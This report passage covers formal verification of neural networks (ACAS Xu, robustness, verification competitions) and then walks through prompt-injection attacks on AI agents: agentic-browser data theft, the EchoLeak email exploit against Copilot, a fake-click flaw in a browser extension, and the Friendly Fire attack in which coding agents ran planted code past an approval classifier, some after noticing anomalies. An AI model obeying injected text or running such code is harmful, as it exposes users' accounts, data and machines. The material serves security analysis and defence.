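for every input with 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960. The y's are the scores for clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, so a ψ close to π means that the intruder is flying in almost the opposite direction.

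Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, searches for an input that breaks such a property. If it finds one, anybody can run the network on that input and see the failure. If it rules out every possibility, the property holds. They tested ten properties, with these results:

| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 | Hours for the answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold | 45 | Holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
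| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds for all | 8 |
| Intruder ahead, slower and moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds for all | 3.5 |
| Six further properties, each on one network | 6 | 4 hold, 1 fails, 1 no answer | 100 |

The 35 failures were acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. The failure in the last row was a real error. For some inputs, one network's output did not match the table it was supposed to imitate, and Katz and colleagues proposed retraining the network to correct this.

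### Why a small network can take days to check

Even the small networks of ACAS Xu took about ten days of computing in total. A much smaller example shows where the time goes. Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

The property to prove is that y ≥ 0 for every allowed input.

The method that needs the least computation works out a range for each quantity separately. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second ReLU's range from the first puts y between −1 and 2. Since that range includes negative numbers, the method has not proved the property, but it has not found a counterexample either. The range extends to −1 because the method bounds the two terms separately, even though both depend on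 the same inputs. For y to equal −1, the inputs would need a sum of 0 and a difference of 1 at the same time, which is impossible.

Splitting the problem into two cases recovers this fact. If x1 ≥ x2, the second ReLU passes its input on, so y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which is never negative. If x1 < x2, the second ReLU outputs 0, so y = x1 + x2, which is also never negative. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. The first ReLU needs no split because x1 + x2 cannot be negative.

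Every further ReLU whose input could have either sign can double the number of cases, so practical tools look for ways to avoid splitting. Many current ones bound each ReLU with sloping lines instead of fixed ranges. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, so in the example

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = (x1 + 3·x2 − 1)/2 ≥ −1/2.

This bound is closer to the truth than −1 and took no splitting, though it still does not prove that y ≥ 0. Tighter bounds help because they let a tool dismiss whole groups of cases at once. Reluplex used a different bounding method but benefited in the same way. After it had split on about a tenth of the units, the bounds often made it unnecessary to split on the rest.

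Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast for every network. Their proof shows that a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has the form "a or b or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "not a" is 1 − a, and 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. A network can compute this for each of n conditions and add up the results, with a few extra units to force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1. The total can reach n only if some choice satisfies every condition. A fast method for checking all ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

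That result concerns the worst case, and the ACAS Xu networks have turned out to be far from it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools each settled all 186 combinations of network and property in a slightly enlarged version of the 2017 test. The time limit was 116 seconds per combination, whereas one of the original proofs had taken Reluplex 50 hours. The properties hold in 139 combinations and fail in 47, and the set includes the cases that Reluplex left unanswered. Two researchers had Claude write one of the three tools, Vibecheck, over two months, and it came second in the whole competition.

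### Rounding errors

A proof about a network's mathematics may not hold for the code that runs it. Verifiers usually model the network with exact real numbers, but computers round after each operation, and the accumulated error depends on the order of the operations. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic and so could not guarantee that its answers were correct.

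Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this matters in practice. They used a verifier to certify, for particular pictures, that no slight change would alter the label a small image classifier gave. They then looked for slight changes that did alter it, and found them in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 32 pictures from each of two datasets and five standard routines for running the networks. With the same networks, the number of successes ranged from 8 out of 64 for one routine to 32 out of 64 for another. The rate would be much lower for ordinary pictures, because Jia and Rinard deliberately chose borderline ones, as an attacker also could.

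A verifier can address this by allowing for the worst possible rounding, or designers can restrict a network to coarse values that leave no room for rounding error. The first remedy ties the proof to a particular way of running the network, and Jia and Rinard urge developers of verifiers to state which ways their results cover.

The verifiers are also large programs with bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. When a tool declares a property true, the competition does not yet require a proof that a small kernel could check, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Without such a proof, the verifier is part of the trusted computing base.

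### Proved advice, and a collision anyway

A more serious gap, which exact arithmetic would not fix, is that each of the ten properties concerns one run of one network, but avoiding a collision takes many runs. The system gives advice every second, the aircraft turns, and the next measurements depend on how it turned. At the speeds the head-on property covers, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart meet in less than a second. A turn of three degrees per second makes almost no difference in that time, so a network could satisfy the property and still let the aircraft collide.

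Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop of networks and aircraft. They generously assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows the advice immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. They checked whether the aircraft could ever come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same altitude. To make the problem finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before each run of a network. They then worked backwards from every possible near collision, one second at a time, to see whether any could begin with the aircraft safely out of range of each other.

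Many could, and the search usually took less than a minute to find an example. The same starting positions also led to near collisions when Bak and Tran ran the original networks without rounding. In one example, a fast intruder came up from behind while the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path. The networks advised a turn back into that path, which caused a near collision that would not otherwise have happened.

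Random testing seldom reveals such cases. In simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch of 1.5 million encounters contained about 17 near collisions. When the aircraft started at different altitudes that then converged, about seven near collisions occurred in 150 million encounters. The backward search also found near collisions at combinations of speeds where the simulations had found none.

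Bak and Tran did prove a narrower result, that no near collision can occur if the aircraft itself flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covers 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It applies only to the version of the system that rounds its inputs, but designers could install that version. The method only has to run the networks, so it works for networks of any size or internal design, as long as they have few inputs.

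An attacker's input to this system is the intruder's flight path. The assumption that the intruder flies straight excludes a hostile pilot, and Bak and Tran note that a faster intruder that manoeuvres maliciously can defeat the system. That limit comes from the physics of flight, and the original table has it too.

These findings are bad for the prototype but fairly encouraging for specification. Researchers could state "no near collision" as a precise property of the whole system, find that it was false, and give the designers specific encounters to correct.

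### Robustness around one picture

Networks that recognise images have no table to imitate and no simple geometry to obey. Researchers usually verify a substitute property called local robustness. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define it for a network f and one particular input x̂ as

for all x, ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.

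In words, if a picture x differs from x̂ by at most ε, the network's outputs for the two differ by at most δ. For a classifier, the usual requirement is that the label stays the same. The difference between two pictures often means the largest change to any single pixel. With ε = 1/255, every pixel can become brighter or darker by one step out of the 255 in an ordinary image file.

This formula is much weaker than "the network recognises every stop sign". A network that labels every picture "stop sign" is perfectly robust. Even when the label for x̂ is correct, the formula covers only near-copies of that one picture. A stop sign on another street makes a different picture, and a sticker, a patch of snow or one of the printed signs that redirected vision-language planners changes some pixels by far more than ε.

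A specification for every stop sign would need a formal definition of which images show one, and that definition is missing, as it is for handwritten 7s. Cordeiro and colleagues find this gap in most applications. Researchers therefore use small neighbourhoods around the pictures in a dataset as an approximation. The road-sign test in the 2026 competition has 45 questions, which cover three networks, three photographs for each network and five sizes of change to each photograph. Another test checks whether a network still recognises objects in a room when the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

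### How far verification had got by 2026

Verification tools are improving quickly, and their annual competition gives a fair picture of the field. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with eight teams and 25 sets of questions. The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 30 sets, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part. The reports on both contests still call neural network verification an open problem.

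The range of networks and properties in 2026 was wide:

| Learned component | Adjustable numbers in the network | Property to check |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advice throughout a region of the five measurements |
| Predictors for databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | Bounded error, or a larger output for a larger input |
| Power-grid planner | 4,000 to 680,000 | Plans that come close to obeying the grid's physical limits |
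| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | The same label throughout a region around reworded sentences |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same label when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The same label when selected pixels change |

Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the questions about VGG-16 allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few units undecided. By contrast, α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 questions about a group of much smaller image classifiers, even though their designers had trained them to be provably robust. (The organisers had included many questions that they knew to be hard.)

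Such training also lowers accuracy. One of those classifiers labels 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and a verifier can certify that 66% stay correctly labeled when pixels change by up to 2/255. A network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255 labels 57% correctly, and the verifier can certify 35%.

Language models use the transformer design, whose internal operations are harder to bound than ReLUs. The competition uses transformers shrunk to two or three layers to make verification feasible. They label about 60% of pictures correctly.

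*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related approach to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 first converts its input text into lists of numbers, and the method tries to certify that the model would still predict the same next token if those numbers shifted slightly. For shifts of up to 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 samples. A less cautious setting certified 54%, but tests showed that some of those certificates were wrong. The evidence that the cautious setting is reliable also comes from tests, so its certificates are weaker than proofs. An attacker would also change the words themselves, which probably shifts the numbers by far more than 0.002.

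The competition's test of a sentence classifier is closer to what an attacker would do. The classifier might detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies those numbers. The researchers generated many rewordings of a sentence and found the smallest box that contains the numbers for all of them. They asked for a proof that the network gives the correct label everywhere in the box. Such a proof covers every rewording whose numbers fall in the box, including ones nobody generated. It does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, and an attacker can look for a rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

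### Which learned components have a specification

The most useful specifications in these tests come from a source independent of the network. For ACAS Xu, the sources are its table and the geometry of collisions. A database holds the true position of every record, so engineers can state how far a prediction may be from it. The power-grid planner has to obey physical laws. In each case the inputs are quantities with known meanings, and a conventional program could judge whether an output is acceptable. If the networks are small enough, engineers can prove important facts about them. If a fallback controller is available, they can instead check the outputs as the system runs.

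An image classifier allows only a partial specification, such as robustness around known pictures. A general language-model agent is harder still to specify, and larger computers would not help much. Even if a verifier could handle the biggest models in use, anyone who wanted to prove that an email assistant always does what its owner wants would have to define the right action for every possible mailbox and every message a stranger might send. There is no table of right answers to compare the assistant with, and no physical law that separates a reasonable request from a malicious one.

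Narrower properties, such as "the assistant never sends mail outside the company", are easy to write down. But conventional code can enforce that rule on the assistant's tool calls, just as it could keep the adding service's answers positive. Most properties that would require a proof about the model itself are ones nobody knows how to write down.

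## AI assistants in the browser and the mailbox

Browsers have long enforced a simple, precise rule that stops a malicious page in one tab from reading the bank statement in another. An AI assistant in the browser can read both pages, and it acts with the user's authority. Researchers have used such assistants to carry private data from one website to another and out of a company's mailbox, usually without breaking the browser's rule.

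### The same-origin policy

When a customer logs in to a bank's website, the bank gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request. The bank treats any request that carries the cookie as coming from the customer. Most web pages contain scripts, small programs that the browser runs when the page loads. Without restrictions, a script on any page could fetch the customer's bank statement and send it to a stranger.

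The restriction is the same-origin policy, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out formally in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. They define the origin of a page w as

o(w) = (scheme, host, port).

The scheme is the protocol, such as http or https. The host is the name of the site, such as www.example.com, and the port is a number that identifies one service on that host. A script on page k may read data belonging to page s only if the two pages have the same origin, written o(k) = o(s). All three parts have to match, so the encrypted and unencrypted versions of a site have different origins.

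The policy restricts only software. A customer may still copy an account number from the bank's page and paste it into a shop's form, because the customer has knowingly chosen to share it.

Engineers design mainstream browsers for isolation, but nobody has formally verified one. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025), of Google's Chrome security team, describes the same-origin policy as a fundamental boundary, alongside Site Isolation, which keeps different sites in separate processes. Parker does not claim that either is proven, and browser makers regularly patch holes in both. Browsers are therefore only an analogy for verified systems. Suppose, though, that somebody did prove the policy for a whole browser, so that no script could read another origin's data, and the browser's maker then added an assistant.

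### An assistant with the user's privileges

In an agentic browser, a language model can read pages, click and fill in forms for the user. Much of its value comes from working across sites, for instance by collecting ingredients on one and filling a shopping cart on another. Because the model keeps a history of what it has read, its input can still include a bank page when it opens an untrusted page. If the untrusted page contains a prompt injection, the model may write the bank details into that page.

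The imagined theorem still holds after this attack, because it covers only scripts, and no script read anything it should not have. The agent did the reading, and the browser gave it the same freedom that the policy gives the user. The developers could strengthen the theorem by treating the agent as a script, but then the agent could not carry the list of ingredients to the shop.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven agentic browsers early in 2026 for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They demonstrated a complete attack on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in which a malicious page used the agent to steal the contents of a page from another origin. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet gave their agents enough access for a similar theft if a prompt injection succeeded. Brave, Edge and Firefox had more limited assistants and stronger security. Roesner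 and Kohlbrenner conclude that in several of these products the same-origin policy is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Their attack also requires the sensitive site to allow other pages to embed it and to have lenient cookie settings.

Data can also cross between origins without an attacker. Wang and colleagues give the example of a page that displays part of another site in a frame. When a user asks the agent to summarise the page and put the summary in a text box, the agent includes what it saw in the frame, and the site hosting the page receives data that its own scripts could not have read. They tested five agentic browsers and six language models, and found violations of the same-origin policy both with and without attacks.

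### Old web attacks in a new form

In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* offered a general way to analyse such failures. It divides the agent's surroundings into four trust zones. The chat context holds the conversation and everything the agent has read. Third-party servers usually run the model itself. Each website that the user visits is a browsing origin, with its own private data, and the external network is everything else, including attackers' sites. An agent's tools move data between these zones, and Trail of Bits names four kinds of movement that can break a security boundary:

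| Violation | Where the data goes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the external network into the chat context | The agent reads a stranger's page or PDF |
| CTX_IN | From a browsing origin into the chat context | The agent opens a site where the user is logged in |
| REV_CTX_IN | From the chat context into a browsing origin | The agent logs the user in, or adds to the browsing history |
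| CTX_OUT | From the chat context to the external network | The agent makes a request that an attacker can observe |

Each of these can be harmless, and most useful tasks need at least one, but the damage depends on how they are combined. With INJECTION alone, the team got an agent to state that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. Adding REV_CTX_IN let a malicious page log the user in to an attacker-controlled account, where the user might enter private information. Combining INJECTION with CTX_OUT leaked the conversation, and adding CTX_IN to those two let the team take data from other websites where the user was logged in.

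Trail of Bits compares these attacks with two that were common on the early web. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to display text that the browser treats as part of the site's code. The text runs as a script with the site's origin, so the same-origin policy lets it read the site's data. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes the browser send a request to another site. The browser attaches the user's cookie, and the other site carries out the request as if the user had made it.

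The theft from other websites resembles request forgery, because the agents' requests carried the user's cookies. It is worse in one respect, because an agent reads the reply and can pass it on. The same-origin policy normally prevents a page that forges a request from reading the reply.

Web developers largely know how to prevent cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. They can prevent the first by marking a visitor's text so that the browser displays it without running it, and the second by requiring each form to include a secret value that a page from another origin cannot read. Language models have no equivalent of the defence against cross-site scripting or of the parameterised query.

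Trail of Bits does not name the products it attacked because their makers declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and vendors agree when to publish. It found that many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security patches. An attacker could therefore follow a prompt injection with an ordinary attack on the browser's code.

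### Origin rules for agents

The simplest protection that Trail of Bits recommends is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser that has none of the user's cookies, history or stored data. An agent hijacked by prompt injection then cannot steal from the user's accounts or act in them. The user could still log in there when a task requires it. Trail of Bits also suggests replacing broad tools with small, single-service ones. It is less hopeful about showing users everything the model is about to read, because few people will check a long document carefully.

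For the longer term, it proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation, counting each file as an origin of its own, and would apply these rules:

- While the list is empty, the agent may make any request.
- With one origin on the list, it may make requests only to that origin.
- With two or more, it may make no requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

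Engineers could specify these rules formally and prove that conventional code enforces them, whatever the model does. The cross-site theft would fail because an agent that had read the attacker's page could no longer open the bank's.

The rule still allows some leaks. Text the user types into the conversation has no origin, so a single malicious page could get the agent to send it that text. The rule is also weak on sites where strangers can post. Trail of Bits stole contact names and snippets of messages from an Instagram account by sending its owner a direct message. The attacker's message and the owner's private messages have the same origin. The extended policy would stop the agent from sending the private messages to another site, but not from putting them in a reply on Instagram.

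A larger difficulty is that the rule forbids a lot of legitimate work. An agent that has opened two shops to compare prices could not place an order at either. Wang and colleagues built a more permissive version called SOPGuard, which labels each piece of data with its origin and passes the labels on to whatever the agent writes from that data. If the agent tries to write data into a page with a different origin, the browser asks the user to approve it. In their tests, SOPGuard eliminated every violation and made the browser 2% to 6% slower. Its protection depends on how carefully the user reads each request, and someone who approves many harmless transfers in a day may not notice a harmful one.

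Google chose a different compromise for Chrome. Parker describes Agent Origin Sets, which give the agent one list of sites it may read for a task and another where it may also click and type. Chrome does not give the model content from any other site, even when a permitted page embeds it. A gating function decides which sites are relevant, and it never receives untrusted web content, so a malicious page cannot pass it instructions directly. The version at launch was simpler and tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act.

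Once the lists are fixed, Chrome can enforce them with ordinary code. Specifying how to choose them is harder, because "relevant to the task" has no formal definition. Chrome uses a language model to judge relevance when the agent tries to visit a new site. Data can still move between sites on the lists, and a malicious review on a shop's page might influence an order at that shop. Google adds other defences for such cases, including a separate model that can veto actions and a requirement that the user confirm purchases.

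### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

A mailbox is designed to receive messages from strangers alongside private ones. The AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's email, files and chat messages. Outsiders cannot talk to it, but they can email people who use it. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one such email could make Copilot send private data to an attacker. They named the vulnerability EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

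*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' account, describes an attack in which the attacker emails an employee who uses Copilot. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search for relevant material could retrieve the attacker's email along with internal documents. The model then followed the instructions in the email, and private data went to the attacker's server as soon as the employee's screen displayed the answer. The attacker could obtain anything in the model's context, including the conversation so far and any documents Copilot had retrieved.

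Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and the attack got past all of them:

- A classifier, itself a learned component, looked for prompt injections in incoming material.
- A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers.
- A content security policy, which is a list of the sites from which a page may load content, restricted where the employee's browser would connect.
- Copilot normally cited its sources, which could have alerted the employee to the strange email.

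In *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, Reddy and Gujral (2025) trace each step of the attack to the safeguard it defeated. The filter missed some links, and the data left through a Microsoft service on the approved list. These were conventional mistakes. A specification could have required that displaying an answer never sends any of its contents to an outside server. A proof of that property would have to cover the filter, the browser and every service on the list, which is a lot of code. But it would hold whatever the model wrote, so the attacker's email could not have extracted any data through the display.

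The email could still have led the model to give the employee false information about a project or leave out something important, because the model would still have treated a stranger's text as an instruction. No proof about links addresses this. Better classifiers may catch more cases, but Ravia explains that the email's instructions read as though they were meant for its human recipient. Ordinary business email is full of instructions, and whether one is malicious often depends on facts that are not in the text.

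Willison (2025), a software developer who writes often about prompt injection, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Trail of Bits calls these CTX_IN, INJECTION and CTX_OUT. Removing any one prevents the theft. Reddy and Gujral favour keeping untrusted text away from private data, so that Copilot would answer from internal sources by default and use outside email only when an employee explicitly asks. That would probably have stopped EchoLeak in most cases, but it would make the assistant less useful to anyone who works mainly with customers.

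The discoverers' publications differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia knew of no setting that would have prevented the attack, but Aim Security's Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, notes that companies could configure Copilot to ignore outside email.

Microsoft took about five months to repair the vulnerability. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and said by June that it had solved them. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It published the vulnerability on 11 June with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports no evidence that anyone exploited it maliciously, and Microsoft told Aim Security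 that no customers were affected.

Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, told Goldman that a lasting fix would require either models that separate trusted instructions from untrusted data or mandatory controls in the software around them.

### A click that nobody made

A vulnerability in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, also let an attacker get the assistant to read a user's email, but this time the model made no error.

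The Claude for Chrome extension can start certain tasks when the user clicks a button on Anthropic's website. Manifold Security, a security company, found that other extensions could trigger these tasks by faking the click (The Hacker News, 2026). Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome did not check. The attack only worked if the user had installed a malicious extension with permission to run scripts on Anthropic's site. That is a substantial requirement, though people do install extensions without checking their permissions closely.

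Anthropic had already limited the harm a fake click could do. In April 2026, another company, LayerX, found that a malicious extension could give Claude arbitrary instructions, a flaw it named ClaudeBleed. Anthropic responded in May by restricting such outside requests to nine fixed tasks. A fake click could therefore start only one of these, but three of them read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. The user had to approve the task before Claude read anything, unless they had turned on "Act without asking".

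A proof could have excluded this flaw by showing that the extension starts a task only if a person has clicked to request it. This property does not depend on how the model behaves, and The Hacker News notes that the attack worked the same way with three different Claude models. An attempt to prove the property would have failed at the code that handles clicks, much as the proof about positive sums fails on overflow. Manifold suggests a one-line fix that rejects clicks made by scripts.

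However, somebody would have had to think of the property. A proof that the extension never crashes, like those Claude wrote for open-source libraries, would not have revealed the problem, because the extension handled the fake click without error. A careful specification would probably include the rule that only the user can start a task, because that is a natural requirement for an assistant with access to someone's email.

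Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day and then closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. The Hacker News found the same code in the version Anthropic released on 7 July, and no patch was available a week later. Anthropic also closed a second report, about a setting in the address of the extension's side panel that could turn off all permission checks. Only the extension could set that address, so attackers had no direct way to use the setting, but Manifold was concerned that another bug might give them one.

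By the test proposed earlier for verified systems, the fake click calls for more verification, but verification could fix only part of EchoLeak. Even with the click fixed, Claude for Chrome would still have the weakness behind EchoLeak, because a real user who starts the Gmail task is asking a model to read messages from strangers.

Malicious extensions remain a broader problem. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) reported that such extensions could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Anthropic's.

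### What browser makers now say

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people, calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and says its nature makes deterministic guarantees challenging. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached much the same conclusion that month. According to Fortune (2025), the browser maker Brave has warned that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to these attacks.

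OpenAI tries to find attacks before outsiders do. It trained a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser, let the model try each idea on a simulated copy of the agent, and rewarded it for success. In one test, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks it had found and released the new version to all users. This makes successful attacks rarer and harder to carry out, but each round covers only what the attacking model has found, so defenders must still keep up with new attacks, which proofs were supposed to make unnecessary.

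Google also treats prompt injection as an open problem and pays up to $20,000 for reports of serious breaches in Chrome's agent. In its guidance for WebMCP, which lets websites offer tools directly to agents, Google warns that attackers can manipulate agents through tools the agents trust, as Montti (2026) reports in *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*. Perplexity has published research on reducing prompt injection, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, rated Comet among the most autonomous agents it covered and found no safety evaluation or outside testing of it.

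When Roesner and Kohlbrenner sent their findings to the companies, Brave, Google and Microsoft gave substantive responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack, and Anthropic had not replied by April 2026.

People have disagreed from the start about whether these products should exist. In August 2025, Willison expected that the idea of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed" and that nobody could build one safely. Anthropic began piloting one that same week, with prominent warnings about the risks. It still called the extension a beta in July 2026 but has since released it generally. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says that improved defences against prompt injection gave the company the confidence to do so. The extension uses the user's existing logins, so a successful injection can reach any account the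 user has open.

OpenAI advises people to use Atlas's logged-out mode whenever a task does not need their accounts. This is close to the isolation Trail of Bits recommends, except that users have to remember to turn it on.

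## Coding agents that inspect hostile code

A browser assistant that obeys a stranger's text can misuse the accounts its user has open. A coding agent can do more damage because it can run programs on the developer's computer, as well as read and edit a project's files. Developers also use these agents to look for security holes in other people's code, as the programmer who examined lean-zip did. Whoever wrote the code's comments and documentation can plant text there for the agent to read.

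### The Friendly Fire study

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute published Friendly Fire, an attack on this kind of security review. According to the institute's *Exploit Brief*, they copied geopy, a Python library that looks up map coordinates, and added a few files, including a program of their own. Text in the copy led the agents to treat that program as part of the job. When asked to perform security testing on the folder, the agents ran the program on the user's machine without asking for approval.

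Milanov and Khlaaf tested Anthropic's Claude Code with three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. They used standard installations without plugins and switched on the mode that lets the agent work unattended for long periods, which Anthropic calls auto-mode and OpenAI calls auto-review. In this mode, a learned classifier decides which commands can run without the user's approval. Both companies offer the mode as a safer alternative to giving the agent unrestricted access.

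The attack therefore got past two safeguards, the model's own caution and the classifier. The tested setup had no sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can read, change and contact, so commands ran directly on the user's machine (The Hacker News, 2026).

Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files were not part of the official geopy, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the planted program did not match its supposed source code. Both models ran the program anyway, much as GPT-4o described the obstacle in front of the robotic vehicle and then ordered it forward. When Milanov and Khlaaf asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether geopy's source contained prompt injections, both answered no. Claude Code had earlier stopped a cruder injection, in which the maintainer of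 another library told agents to delete code.

Milanov and Khlaaf report that the attack succeeded many times but give no success rate. They stopped once their program had run and did not try to take over the rest of the machine. The Hacker News reported no known use of the method by real attackers. Users who leave the autonomous mode off are not exposed in the same way, but they have to approve many more commands themselves.

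The attack falls outside the disclosure policies of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Milanov and Khlaaf contacted both companies anyway and offered to help them reproduce it, but the brief records no reply from either. Anthropic had issued three patches in the previous six months for attacks through a project's configuration files, which can change an agent's settings. Friendly Fire needs no configuration file because it works through ordinary text, which an agent has to read to do a review.

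### A scanner that runs what it scans

Conventional security scanners also read hostile files, and some have bugs that those files can exploit. But a scanner doesn't need to run the code it examines, and engineers could specify and prove that it never does. A coding agent runs code on purpose, because building and testing a program is often the best way to confirm a bug. It runs that code with the developer's privileges, which makes it a confused deputy with access to the developer's keys and files.

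In Friendly Fire, the agent's review triggered the attack. Nothing in geopy's own code used the planted program, so a developer who only installed the altered library would not have run it. Milanov and Khlaaf point out that this is a problem for companies that have an agent check every library update for tampering, because the check itself can run the attacker's code. Checking updates is a sensible precaution, since attackers do tamper with popular libraries (a recent example is PyTorch Lightning, a tool for training neural networks).

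Other researchers have found the same weakness elsewhere. *Comment and Control* describes an attack by Aonan Guan and two Johns Hopkins University researchers on three agents that work inside GitHub, including Anthropic's security-review tool. The Hacker News mentions another attack that used a fake bug report to hijack coding agents in 85% of attempts. In tests by the security company Straiker, 36% of successful attacks on coding agents ran code on the developer's machine.

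Friendly Fire is also relevant to the large proof projects of 2026, because agents that write proofs about open-source libraries have to read those libraries. A sound proof checker would reject a hijacked agent's proof of a false theorem, but only if the checker runs somewhere the agent cannot alter.

### Testing the claim that models cannot be fixed

Milanov and Khlaaf believe that developers cannot fix the flaw in the model itself, because language models cannot reliably tell data from instructions they should follow. They expect that some variation of their attack may always exist for any model. This could mean that training will never guarantee complete resistance, which no test can refute because a test covers only the attacks somebody tried. It could also mean that training makes little practical difference, which can be settled by measurements like the many that companies published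 in 2026.

The measured success rate of attacks depends heavily on the attacker. Static attackers use text written in advance, while adaptive attackers revise their text based on the agent's responses. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that adaptive attackers defeated twelve published defences.

Companies that build models publish their results in system cards, the safety reports released with new models. VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder give figures from Anthropic's cards, some of which come from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of attacks by an automated red team. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is an outside test in which a security company hid prepared attacks in office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. Where a source distinguishes between models with and without additional safeguards,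 the figures below are for models without them.

| Model | Task | Attacker and attempts | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer's screen | 1 attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer's screen | 200 attempts | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
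| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
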